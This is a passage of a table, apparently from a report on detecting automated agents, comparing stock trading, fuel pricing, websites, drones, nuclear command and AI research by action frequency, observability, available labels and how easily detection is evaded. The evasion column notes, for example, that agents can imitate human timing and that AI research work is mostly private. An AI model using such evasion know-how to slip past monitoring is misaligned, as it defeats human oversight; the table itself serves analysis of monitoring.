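| Stock trading | Tens of thousands of orders a day in one stock | Yes, to the millisecond or better | Exchange labels in a few datasets | Hard for fast traders, easy for slow ones |
| Fuel and retail pricing | From several price changes a day to one a week | Partly; competitors' prices are public, but costs and instructions are not | Almost none | Easy, since a short delay costs little |
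| Websites and online accounts | Hundreds of actions in a visit; thousands of posts from a busy account | Yes, when the observer controls the site | Good in experiments, scarce elsewhere | Moderate; agents can change tools or imitate human timing |
| Drones and other autonomous weapons | Many attacks in a large war, few in peacetime | Sometimes, as when the observer jams the control link | Little; sealed records could supply it | Costly against an equal enemy, easy against a weak one |
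| Nuclear command | No launches and a few exercises a year | Rarely | None available to outsiders | Very easy |
| AI research | A few releases a year and some public code | Almost never | Internal logs that the laboratory controls | Easy, because most of the work is private |
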